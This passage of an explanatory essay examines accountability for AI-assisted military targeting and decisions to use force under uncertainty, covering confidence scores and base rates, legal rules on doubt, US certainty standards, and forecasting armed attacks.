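# Accountability for Military AI Decisions to Use Force Under Uncertainty

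## Uncertain evidence, automated advice and the question of who answers

Accountability for military decisions to use force concerns who must explain a decision, to whom, and what happens if the explanation fails. Lawyers, soldiers and philosophers argued about this long before computers. The evidence behind an attack is rarely complete. It may include an intercepted message in a dialect nobody on shift can read, a satellite picture that is weeks old, or a radar track that could be an airliner. Over the past decade, armed forces have given more of the work of gathering and judging such evidence to artificial intelligence (AI) software. People still sign most of the orders, but they increasingly rely on conclusions they did not reach themselves and sometimes cannot inspect.

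The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in early 2026, about ten times what had been possible before. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by then every US combatant command, the headquarters for operations in a region or field of activity, had licences for Maven. It also repeats a comparison that officials like: with Maven, one Army corps did with 20 people the targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Because this compares staff numbers in an exercise with those in a real war, it is weak evidence of how often the smaller team picked the right target.

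### Advice, weapons and wars

A decision-support system is software that gathers and ranks information or recommends an action, while a person formally decides. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) sorts the military uses of these systems into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. For example, a program might plot every vehicle that drones have seen in a district, forecast where an enemy unit will move, or propose which of forty buildings to hit first. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. It need not contain any AI, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

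An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter will attack the farmer unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system has no effect until a person believes the output and acts on it. Armed forces therefore tend to present decision support as the safer option, and the outcome depends heavily on what that person does.

The border is less firm than the definitions suggest. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. The same launcher can therefore fall on either side of the border depending on a setting. Palantir's representatives have also described an arrangement close to the border, as Rozouvan reports in *Special Report* (2026) for the defence publisher Janes. An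 operator approves a target, and the software then connects the sensor that found it to the weapon that will hit it. This counts as decision support because a person formally decides, but how much the person really decides depends on the time and information available, and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

These examples all concern targeting, which here means finding, checking, approving and striking particular people or objects during a conflict. The resort to force, which is a state's decision to begin armed conflict or to use force in self-defence, falls under different law. International humanitarian law governs how a war is fought, including targeting, while the United Nations Charter governs whether a state may start fighting. The Charter prohibits force between states, with explicit exceptions.

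*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could enter a decision on war. One is automated self-defence, where a state in effect lets a machine start hostilities. Uncrewed submarines from rival navies might escalate against each other, or a program might respond to a cyber attack with an act of war. The other is decision support, where a system predicts what an adversary will do or recommends a course of action, and political leaders still make the final decision. Governments have publicly rejected full automation for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use them. That agreement leaves open how much AI-generated analysis reaches the leader who decides.

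Erskine and Miller concede that their forecast is speculative. They rely mostly on indirect evidence, namely that intelligence agencies already use AI in collection and analysis and that contractors have reportedly tested tools that anticipate an adversary's attacks. The documented cases come overwhelmingly from targeting, and their lessons may apply to decisions to go to war, but only with care. A military staff may make hundreds of targeting decisions in a day, often about physical facts such as what a building contains, whereas a cabinet decides on war rarely and in secret, and usually most needs to know what another government intends.

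### A targeting process in six steps

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the official targeting manual of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes targeting as a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessment of the results. It separates deliberate targeting, which plans strikes on known targets ahead of time, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours.

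*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the conflict-monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute and published in July 2026, uses a simpler scheme that shows more clearly where software is used. It follows a fictional strike through the stages of data, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and assessment. The case is invented and its makers are critics of military AI, so it is not evidence of how often things go wrong, but it is useful for showing what each person in the process can see.

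An army watching a town across the border collects satellite images, phone records, social media posts and camera footage, and its algorithms scan the images for anything unusual. In a month they flag twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Real systems handle far more data. CSIS reports that the Maven deployment at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to view one day of the firm's imagery. At these volumes, software selects what people look at long before anyone considers an attack.

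The army tracks every phone that enters the area around the community centre. The system intercepts and translates a text from one of these phones, and the translation includes the words "launching soon". The analyst can see the original but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and gives him a score of seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, which is the threshold for classifying someone as a member. The evidence behind the score includes his online contacts, six phone calls and three trips near a military base. Because the text message has triggered an emergency procedure, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the classification.

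In the next step, selection, a drone arrives over the community centre, and its recognition software labels the objects that four people are loading onto trucks as crates, and the people as males of military age. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected to recent attacks and urges a strike before the convoy leaves. In a system such as Maven, software also ranks the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, to help choose the means of attack. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, lists estimating collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and their property, among the tasks that AI tools now assist or perform.

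A Maven user can order the strike from the same screen that displayed the target. An autonomous weapon would operate only at this step, since it finds and attacks its target during the mission. Decision-support tools can appear at every step.

The last step in the cycle is assessment. Operators watch the effects through drone or satellite feeds, and AI tools can help estimate the damage and draft the report on the operation. The assessment informs the next round of targets, and it may also be the first record available to anyone who later asks why Christo died.

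By the time a commander approves the attack, the label "member of the opposing army" has passed through a machine translation, a registration database, a scoring model and a hurried review. The US admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That can be true of Christo's case, but it doesn't establish what the person who approved the strike could have known.

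### Answering for a decision

Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone entitled to judge it, and to face consequences. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) defines it as answerability, with three conditions: the decision-maker recognises the other party's authority, the other party can ask questions, and the decision-maker's power has limits. Responsibility is a separate idea, and lies with the person or body to whom a decision and its harm can rightly be attributed.

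The philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes forensic accountability from agent accountability, and Lechterman (2021) applies the distinction to AI in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*. Forensic accountability links a person to a past act and its consequences, as a criminal trial does, to determine whether blame or punishment is due. Agent accountability belongs to a continuing relationship in which a principal delegates a task and supervises the work, as an employer does with an employee or voters do with a government.

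An institution can be much more accountable to some people than to others. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its projects affect. Similarly, a targeting unit might report every strike to its commander, meet every internal standard and pass every audit, while the family of someone it killed by mistake has nobody to question. When a defence ministry insists that its process is accountable and a human rights group disagrees, they may be talking about accountability to different people.

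Philosophers also disagree about whether accountability requires responsibility. On one prominent view, nobody can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. On another, a person may have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done without being at fault. The second view fits military life better, since commanders routinely answer for what their units do. A 2026 conference paper, *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, distinguishes who is to blame when an AI system causes harm from who must pay compensation. It argues that the two questions require different information and that answering one does not settle the other. A state could then owe money to a victim's family even if no individual deserved blame. The hardest cases are what writers on the subject call responsibility gaps, in which a machine is involved in a harm and no person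 seems to meet the conditions for blame.

RUSI insists that automation does not remove accountability, and that commanders, analysts and technicians must answer for mistakes that kill civilians. This demand is reasonable, but a court would still have to decide which of those people should answer for which part of a mistake. To do that, it needs to know what each of them knew and could have checked.

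### Doubt about the world and doubt about the decision

Writing on military AI often treats uncertainty as a single problem. At least two kinds of doubt are involved, and they need different remedies.

Doubt about whether a building is a barracks concerns the world, and better reconnaissance may settle it. Doubt about why the system and its users concluded that it was a barracks concerns the decision, and settling it takes records, testimony and some understanding of the software. Either doubt can exist without the other. A force may destroy a real barracks for reasons that nobody can reconstruct, or keep a complete file, with every source and signature, on a supposed barracks that turns out to have been a clinic.

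The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a decision to go to war can be based on a mistake and still be open to examination. The American and British governments were wrong about Iraq's weapons, but a British inquiry could examine how ministers had reached their view because officials had written memoranda and could give evidence. Erskine and Miller worry that a state that in future goes to war on the output of a system it cannot audit may be unable to explain, defend or even fully understand its decision.

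Doubt about the world divides further by whether anyone could have removed it in time. Unresolved uncertainty is doubt that an available check would have removed, had anyone made it. The strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 may be an example. Iran says it killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). According to RUSI, the cause appears to have been faulty historical data and a lack of diligence. If so, a fresh look at the site might have removed the doubt. Irresolvable uncertainty is doubt that no available check could remove before the decision has to be made. For example, if a rival leader has moved troops to the border but has not yet decided whether to attack, there is no decision for an intelligence service to discover.

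The line between avoidable and unavoidable uncertainty depends on the deadline and who set it. The analyst in Christo's case had three minutes and no translator, and so could not check what the text message meant, but the headquarters that staffed the desk and wrote the emergency procedure could have made checking possible. In the headquarters' defence, an hour spent on translation could have cost lives if "launching soon" did refer to a rocket. But that defence needs a real emergency, and it is much weaker for deliberate targeting, where planners have known about the target for some time. Anyone who claims that the uncertainty was unavoidable should therefore expect to be asked whether they, or someone above them, made it unavoidable.

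Opacity, the inability of people to see how a system reached its output, is different from uncertainty about the target. An opaque image-recognition model can correctly label a tank in open desert, and any analyst can confirm the label by looking. A rule that counts every man who enters a certain building as a fighter is easy to understand, but it leaves great doubt about whether any particular man is one. Opacity does add to doubt about the decision, but so do a missing log and an order given by telephone, and making the software easier to interpret would not help with either of those.

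It also wouldn't help with irresolvable uncertainty, which a commander would face even with completely transparent software. If responsibility required certainty, nobody could be responsible for most of what happens in war, and criminal courts don't require certainty. Erskine and Miller describe a proposal to borrow the rules of evidence that international courts use in war-crimes trials and apply them to AI-informed decisions on war. These rules involve corroboration, contestability and authentication. Corroboration is support for a claim from another source whose errors are independent of the first's. Contestability means that someone has a real chance to challenge a claim or decision and change the outcome. Authentication establishes where information came from and whether anyone has altered it since. An armed force could do all of this well and still hit the wrong building, so it is an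 open question whether good handling of evidence can be a basis for responsibility when certainty is impossible.

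## How certain a decision-maker must be before using force

In Airwars's fictional strike, a man named Christo scored seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army. That score might be a probability of 70 per cent, a ranking against other people in the area, or a total of points for phone calls and journeys on a scale that means nothing outside the program that produced it. A commander who doesn't know which can't tell how much doubt remains. Knowing what the score means still wouldn't tell the commander how much doubt the law permits, and no treaty gives that as a number.

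### What a confidence score means

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "fighter" and "civilian". Most classifiers also give each answer a numerical confidence score, which works as a probability only if the program is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the cases scored at 80 per cent really belong to the category. To check calibration, testers need a large set of scored cases and an independent way of learning the truth about each one. Hospitals often have this, because a biopsy eventually shows whether a scan detected a tumour, but armies often don't, because a strike may kill the person or destroy the object before anyone establishes whether the classification was correct.

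A calibrated program can still be useless. If 2 per cent of a town's residents are fighters, a program that gives every resident a score of 2 per cent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the fighters. Buyers therefore also want to know how often a program catches real fighters and how often it wrongly flags civilians. People easily mistake either figure for the chance that a flagged person is a fighter.

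Suppose 1,000 people live in a district and 20 of them are fighters. A classifier correctly flags 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 19 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians, so 19 of the 68 flags, or 28 per cent, will be right.

The classifier rarely errs about any one civilian, but the district has so many civilians that the false flags outnumber the true ones. What matters is the base rate, meaning the share of fighters in the population before anyone looks at the evidence. With the same classifier and different base rates, the results change like this:

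| Fighters per 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The last row could describe people near a front line, and the first row people in a town behind it. If testers calibrated the scores at the front, they would greatly overstate the danger from people in the town. Measuring overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem. In the first district, the classifier is right about 950 of the 1,000 people, or 95 per cent, but a program that called everyone a civilian would be right about 980.

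A stricter threshold makes a flag more likely to be correct, but it misses more fighters. Suppose the operators raise it until the classifier catches only 60 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of civilians. In the first district it then flags 12 fighters and about five civilians, so a flag is right roughly 70 per cent of the time, but eight fighters go unnoticed. A second source with independent errors could also raise the share of flags that are correct. At the original 28 per cent, a flag is a very poor reason to kill someone but a good reason to look more closely at them, since a flagged person is 14 times as likely to be a fighter as a random resident.

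### Unfamiliar cases and deceptive enemies

This arithmetic assumes that the people a system observes resemble the examples in its training data. Many classifiers divide 100 per cent among a fixed set of categories, so an object unlike anything in that data still gets a label, sometimes with a high score. *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, an essay on the American law and security website Just Security, asks how many children holding sticks were in the data used to train a system to recognise armed adults. If there were none, little evidence supports the system's score for such a child, and the operator's screen may not show this.

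The essay also describes assumptions that hold in one place and fail in another. A system might treat anything flying towards it at more than 300 knots as a threat, although airliners fly that fast too. People digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb, but in some countries road crews work at night because it is cooler. In Gaza, frequently changing phone numbers has reportedly helped to mark people as combatants, but civilians there change numbers because they have lost their phones or service in the war.

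These errors repeatedly affect the same kinds of people. An average error rate of 5 per cent could combine a rate of 1 per cent for shopkeepers with 40 per cent for farmers who carry guns to protect their livestock, and a commander looking at a farmer could not tell from the average that the risk of error was so high. For a similar reason, the essay gives little weight to a military's promise to be right 99.9 per cent of the time if the military can't explain how it applies the law in the remaining cases.

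Tests measure a system's error rate on examples the testers picked, but an enemy who learns what triggers the system will look for inputs that fool it. Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, imagines a weapon that keeps learning new targets from radar images while it circles. The enemy could use ruses to teach it the wrong thing, or could present "adversarial examples", which are inputs that make a program misclassify what it sees. A classifier that errs on 5 per cent of ordinary trucks might err on nearly all trucks disguised to fool it.

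### The legal rules on doubt

The main treaty rules on doubt in targeting are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is in doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is in doubt whether a normally civilian place, such as a school or house, is being used for military action must presume that it is not. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, where "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time.

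Read literally, the word "doubt" in Article 50(1) would prohibit almost every attack. If a well-calibrated program gives an 80 per cent chance that someone is a combatant, attacking carries a 20 per cent chance of killing a protected person, and even a score of 99 per cent leaves some doubt. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024) considers the 80 per cent case and concludes that an army cannot wait for complete certainty, so doubt does not automatically prohibit an attack. Britain and France took a similar position, declaring that the article applies only to "substantial doubt" and that commanders keep their duty to protect their own troops.

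The presumption also helps only when somebody feels doubt. In the strike on the girls' school in Minab, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, American officers reportedly relied on a Defense Intelligence Agency label that still listed the building as part of a naval base. The school had stood behind its own fence for about ten years, as commercial satellite images showed. If nobody in the chain questioned the label, the presumption was never triggered. The duty to verify still applied, and *When Intelligence Fails* questions how data that old could satisfy it when the target was a fixed site that American forces could observe.

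Officials have said that an AI error is unlikely in that case, but a confidence score could easily lead to the same result. A high score can remove a commander's doubt even if no one has checked anything. If the program used the same outdated database, its score would reflect the old mistake, and raising the required score from 80 to 95 per cent would not help. Verification has to use outside information that could show the label is wrong.

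For an autonomous weapon, some of this work has to happen before launch. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Sari (2026) argues that operational and legal criteria gradually narrow the candidate targets, rather than the target being selected in a single choice. People set many of those criteria, so selection is never fully automated, even in a truly autonomous system. On this view, the people who decide where the weapon may search and what it may treat as a tank are already taking part in the selection that Article 57 governs.

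### The American reading

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but lawyers widely regard the duty to verify as part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. They disagree more about whether the presumption of civilian status is also customary. Under American practice, an attack satisfies the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants if the commander believed, reasonably and in good faith, on the information available, that the target was military. *When Intelligence Fails* contrasts this with a stricter reading, under which an attack on a real school breaks the rule whatever the attackers believed, and an honest mistake affects only how much they are to blame.

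Since July 2023, the Defense Department's Law of War Manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Commanders must start from this presumption when they exercise their judgement in good faith. The change reversed the position of the manual's first edition, in 2015, which denied that customary law contains such a presumption. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series recounts that the department had also feared a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians and weaken respect for the law. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, said in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the change would not stop commanders from making timely decisions, even in high-intensity wars.

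*DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) called the revision a well-meant mistake that could endanger civilians and warfighters alike. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, Voss (2023) expected it to cause confusion about how to apply the rule. Much of the problem is the word "indicates", which could mean anything from a hint to near proof. Michael Schmitt, who has written widely on the law of targeting, however, approved of the revision's approach to uncertainty in another post in the Lieber Institute series. He had earlier proposed that a target should count as civilian unless the officer was "fairly confident" that it was lawful, but admitted that it is hard to state exactly how much doubt is too much.

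The 2023 wording seems to have survived the change of government, since *When Intelligence Fails* cites the same paragraph of the Manual after the Minab strike, but the staff and procedures around it have not. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that worked to limit harm during operations. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration also lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a partial restoration of the programme was possible.

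These cuts matter even if the legal text stays the same, because which checks are feasible depends partly on who is available to do them. A team that maps where civilians live can resolve doubts that a lone targeting officer can't. As with the missing translator in Christo's case, a state that chose to do without such a team has a weak claim that checking was not feasible.

### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

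American presidents have also set standards by policy, especially for strikes on suspected terrorists away from recognised battlefields. Barack Obama's 2013 guidance required "near certainty" both that an approved target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. Donald Trump's first administration lowered the standard for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty" and kept "near certainty" for civilians, but it often made exceptions. Common Dreams (2021), quoting The New York Times, reports that officials found "near certainty" was still required that women and children would not be harmed, but only "reasonable certainty" for adult men.

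Joe Biden's rules restored the requirement of near certainty on both points, according to Just Security's *Assessing Biden's Counterterrorism Rules*. They covered every country except Iraq and Syria (Kokotakis, 2023). In early 2025, Trump eased the limits again and let commanders target a wider range of people, as CBS News's *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported.

These phrases apply to different questions, though they sound like points on a scale. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* points out that Obama's standard concerned whether a particular person was at the site. Subordinate military rules covered how sure officials had to be that the person was a terrorist. The distinction matters for software because tracking a phone may show with near certainty that Christo is in the community centre while providing almost no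 evidence that he belongs to the opposing army.

The same article argues that the law itself requires different degrees of certainty in different circumstances. When a senior commander has weeks to decide, plenty of intelligence and several chances to strike, a reasonable person would demand something close to certainty. A soldier under fire may have to act on much less. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, similarly considers the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that an error would cause to the attacking forces or to protected people.

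Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, whom the article quotes, objects even to the phrase "reasonable certainty". Merriam thinks it makes reasonableness sound like a fixed amount of evidence, when it is a flexible standard. Geoffrey Corn, another military lawyer, instead proposes specific standards of proof for different situations, with a very high one for attacks on irregular enemies outside areas of active combat.

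### Whether to fix a number

Neither Merriam nor Corn puts a percentage on certainty, and decision theory helps to explain why. Let p be the probability that the target is a real fighter, B the benefit of a correct strike, and H the harm of a mistaken one. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p is greater than H / (B + H). If a mistake does as much harm as a correct strike does good, p must exceed 50 per cent. If it does nine times as much harm, p must exceed 90 per cent, and if it does 99 times as much, 99 per cent.

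Most lawyers would refuse to decide whether someone is a civilian by weighing that person's life against a military benefit, and the formula also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. Even someone who accepted the formula would need a different threshold for almost every strike. Afina notes that an 80 per cent score for a person in a trench may be less controversial than the same score for someone in a crowded city. A mistake in the city endangers more people. A smaller share of the people there are also lawful targets, so a score calibrated in the trenches would overstate the probability that a given person is one.

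There are still good arguments for setting a numerical threshold. Software needs one anyway. If a system flags everyone who scores above seven out of ten, someone chose that cutoff, and it is better for a commander or lawyer to choose it openly than for a contractor to leave it in a settings file. Inspectors can also check afterwards whether a numerical threshold was met, whereas two headquarters can both claim "reasonable certainty" and kill civilians at very different rates.

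A fixed rule may also counteract commanders' biases. An article in Just Security makes a similar argument about proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. In borderline cases, commanders may unknowingly give too little weight to civilian lives and too much to their own military advantage, so an instruction to hold back when in doubt helps correct the bias. The same reasoning seems to apply to doubt about who the target is.

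A numerical standard also lets planners estimate how many mistakes to expect when an army applies it many times. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being what the planners think it is. They should expect about 100 mistakes, even though every decision met a 90 per cent standard. A government that knows this figure has to decide whether it is acceptable.

The main argument against setting a number is that people would treat it as permission to attack. In a 2025 policy note, HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, warns that decision-support systems could lead to attacks that are "algorithmically justified" but still break the law. An officer with a score of 91 and a threshold of 90 may stop checking the target, even if a five-minute check would resolve the doubt and Article 57 therefore requires it. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt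 and Schauss (2019) likewise resist treating the required certainty as a single threshold that a commander either reaches or misses.

A threshold works better for ruling out targets than for authorising strikes. An army could forbid anyone to nominate a target below a certain score, provided that testers had calibrated the score for that place and that kind of target. A person would still have to decide whether the evidence for the remaining targets was good enough. Afina comes close to this position by treating the threshold as guidance for a commander, who must also consider other intelligence and the rules of engagement. This approach would not satisfy someone who wants a fixed rule for when force is allowed, but it would open at least one part of the decision to inspection.

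Jenks also raises a difficulty about fairness between people and machines. Many people seem to tolerate a pilot mistaking a school for a command post more readily than an AI-enabled aircraft making the same mistake, even when the evidence and results are similar. Jenks isn't sure why. One possible reason is that the pilot's mistake may happen only once, while every copy of the program may repeat the same one. That would justify stricter testing before an army uses the program, but it would not obviously justify a different standard of certainty for the individual attack.

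### Proving an armed attack

Deciding whether to resort to force involves different uncertainties. The United Nations Charter allows a state to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, so its leaders need to know whether an attack has happened and who carried it out. They must also judge whether force is necessary and how much would be proportionate.

In its 2003 judgment in *Oil Platforms*, a case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice closely examined the evidence for the American claim of self-defence. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and three days later American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf. In April 1988 a mine damaged the warship USS Samuel B. Roberts, and four days later American forces attacked more platforms.

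The Court held that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible for armed attacks on it. The American evidence about the missile included satellite images and witness testimony, but the judges found it insufficient. Investigators of the mine attack had found other mines in the same area with serial numbers matching Iranian stock, evidence the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The Court refused to accept the American attacks as self-defence, but it rejected Iran's claim for compensation on separate grounds.

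The Court never said how much proof would have been enough. Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised this omission in a separate opinion. A government reading the judgment learns that matching serial numbers did not meet the burden of proof, but not whether the judges wanted a probability of 75 or 95 per cent, or thought in such terms at all.

The judgment also leaves less room for honest error than the American reading of targeting law does. The Court treated the necessity of self-defence as a strict and objective requirement that left the state no discretion. The American government had responded within days, and the judges ruled on that response about fifteen years later. A state that relies on quick automated analysis would face the same problem more acutely, because it would have to show a court much more than that its software had identified a culprit.

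### Predicting an attack

Proof is even harder when the attack hasn't happened yet. Many states and scholars accept that a state may act first if an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from an 1842 letter by the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who required the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming". Some writers go further and would allow a state to act in the last feasible window before the attack, particularly against cyber operations or weapons of mass destruction. A state that acts earlier has to rely more on a forecast.

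Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, expect governments to use machine learning for such forecasts and see benefits in it. A program could estimate the damage from waiting too long and from striking at a false alarm. Health officials routinely compare these kinds of errors, but Deeks, Lubell and Murray doubt that political and military leaders compare them as carefully when deciding whether to use force.

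False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system examines a rival state every day, never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of quiet days. If one real attack occurs in ten years, the system will produce about 36 false alarms and one correct warning, so less than 3 per cent of its warnings will be right. Such a system could still be valuable for prompting officials to check further, but letting its warnings trigger strikes would be disastrous.

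The scarcity of attacks also limits how well anyone can train or test a forecasting program. Deeks and colleagues note that states have recognised relatively few incidents as armed attacks since 1945, and that the circumstances vary so much that one case may be a poor guide to another. They are more hopeful about detecting cyber attacks, which leave recognisable patterns in network traffic and happen far more often. Newer models learn from much more than a list of past wars and may forecast better than anything available in 2018, but there are still few armed attacks on which to check their calibration.

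Ten cases, for example, would be too few to show whether a forecaster's stated confidence is accurate. A forecaster whose "90 per cent" predictions come true only 80 per cent of the time would still get nine or ten out of ten right more than a third of the time. A government could therefore see a good record and still be unable to tell whether its risk of a needless war was twice what the forecasts implied.

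Some doubt also cannot be resolved, because a rival leader may not have decided yet whether to use force. Even a leader who has decided may be hard to read, since a state may threaten force to get a reaction without intending to use it. Deeks and colleagues cite Iraqi troop movements towards Kuwait in the 1990s as an example.

Rivals may also feed the system false evidence. In one scenario from Deeks and colleagues, an attacker takes over computers in a third country, uses them to attack the victim, and adds fake communications and forged video to make the third country look guilty. If the attacker understands the victim's software, it can shape the false evidence to produce the response it wants. Leaders could not detect this deception from a bare estimate that an attack is 90 per cent likely. Deeks and colleagues therefore want the system to show the evidence behind its estimate, such as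 satellite images of troop movements or the rival's past behaviour, so that leaders can see what is missing.

They make an exception for cyber attacks too fast for any person to answer. In those cases they would let software respond, but only with the smallest effect that stops the attack, until a person can assess the situation. This is a sensible way to act on poor evidence, because officials who can't become more certain in time can at least limit their response.

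### Success and escalation

Just war theory, the tradition of moral argument about when war is permissible, requires a war to have a reasonable prospect of success, even when decision-makers know an attack is coming. For limited uses of force, such as a single missile strike, some theorists add a test of how likely the strike is to escalate into open war. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that answering either test with a percentage would mislead, though both seem to invite one.

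Rankings of military power can account for tanks, money and natural resources, but not for morale, will or luck, which often decide wars. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as enemy deaths and underestimated how long North Vietnam and the Vietcong would keep fighting. A better computer might have processed those statistics faster but still made the same mistake.

Renic's deeper objection is that "success" has no fixed meaning. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or simply surviving as an independent state, and each would have a different probability. In Libya in 2011, a forecasting system would probably have predicted a quick NATO victory, and been right, but the country then collapsed politically. What a just peace looks like and what it is worth are moral and political questions, and Renic fears that leaders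 who receive a precise number will stop asking them.

Forecasting escalation also requires predicting the enemy's choices. A strike that one government intends as limited may look to the other like the start of an invasion, and each response changes what must be forecast next. Renic also worries about action bias, the tendency to do something when doing nothing would be wiser. Goalkeepers facing a penalty tend to dive even when they would do better to stay put, and a screen full of recommended options may encourage leaders to act when they should hold back.

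But leaders have to make these estimates anyway. A president who decides to strike has judged the risk of escalation acceptable, even if nobody stated a percentage, and deciding not to strike also requires a judgement. Renic concedes that people have a dismal record at this. Governments have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory, and in February 2022 both Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. If a number is as flawed as the hunch it would replace, it still has the advantage that others can later compare it with what happened.

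This reply works for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the capital will fall within a week. The experts' mistake about Kyiv is easy to see because they answered that kind of question. Whether a war will succeed has no definite answer until somebody says what would count as success, and no forecasting system can make that choice for a government. Renic's argument is therefore convincing against a single score for the wisdom of a war, but much less convincing against separate estimates of whether a rival will retaliate or an ally will join in.

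Renic proposes deliberately keeping some slack in the process so that leaders have time to weigh political, legal and moral considerations before they act. They could use part of that time to write down what they mean by success, how likely they think it is and what would change their minds. A later inquiry could then test their judgement against the evidence they had. This would be very difficult if the only record were a statement that the prospects seemed reasonable.

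## What war-crimes trials suggest about judging without certainty

Inquiries into decisions to go to war, like the British one on Iraq, work mostly from the files that officials left behind. The Truman presidential library, for example, holds more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. In *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war*, Logan (2026) asks what happens to this kind of accountability when software does part of the reasoning. Logan proposes borrowing rules of evidence from war-crimes trials, a proposal that Erskine and Miller summarise.

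### The missing file

Sarah Logan, who teaches international relations at the Australian National University, starts her argument from how democracies hold officials to account. They have to find out what the officials did, and they rely largely on records to do it. An AI system leaves no record of how it reached its output, or none that people can read. Sometimes the only obstacle is that the reader lacks technical training. In other cases the model is too large for anyone to follow, or its calculation doesn't divide into steps that mean anything on their own. Logan sees explainable AI, which tries to make models' outputs understandable to people, as an attempt to replace the missing record. Researchers in the field assume that no one can be held accountable for a process if no one can see how it works.

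Logan thinks this assumption comes from Western political history. Since the end of the eighteenth century, people have tied good government to openness, but they have seldom specified what a citizen needs to see. Seeing a system also isn't the same as knowing how it works. States have never kept a shared record of their relations. No single archive covers the disputes in the South China Sea, for instance, and governments there look for certainty in treaties and espionage.

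War-crimes courts are Logan's main example of accountability without such a file. At Nuremberg, prosecutors had the captured records of the Nazi state, and the victors could assume the papers were genuine. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations ran from 1993 to 2017, rarely had that advantage. Its judges still convicted people, though they had to decide who was responsible for killings partly from DNA analysis and satellite images that they had no training to assess.

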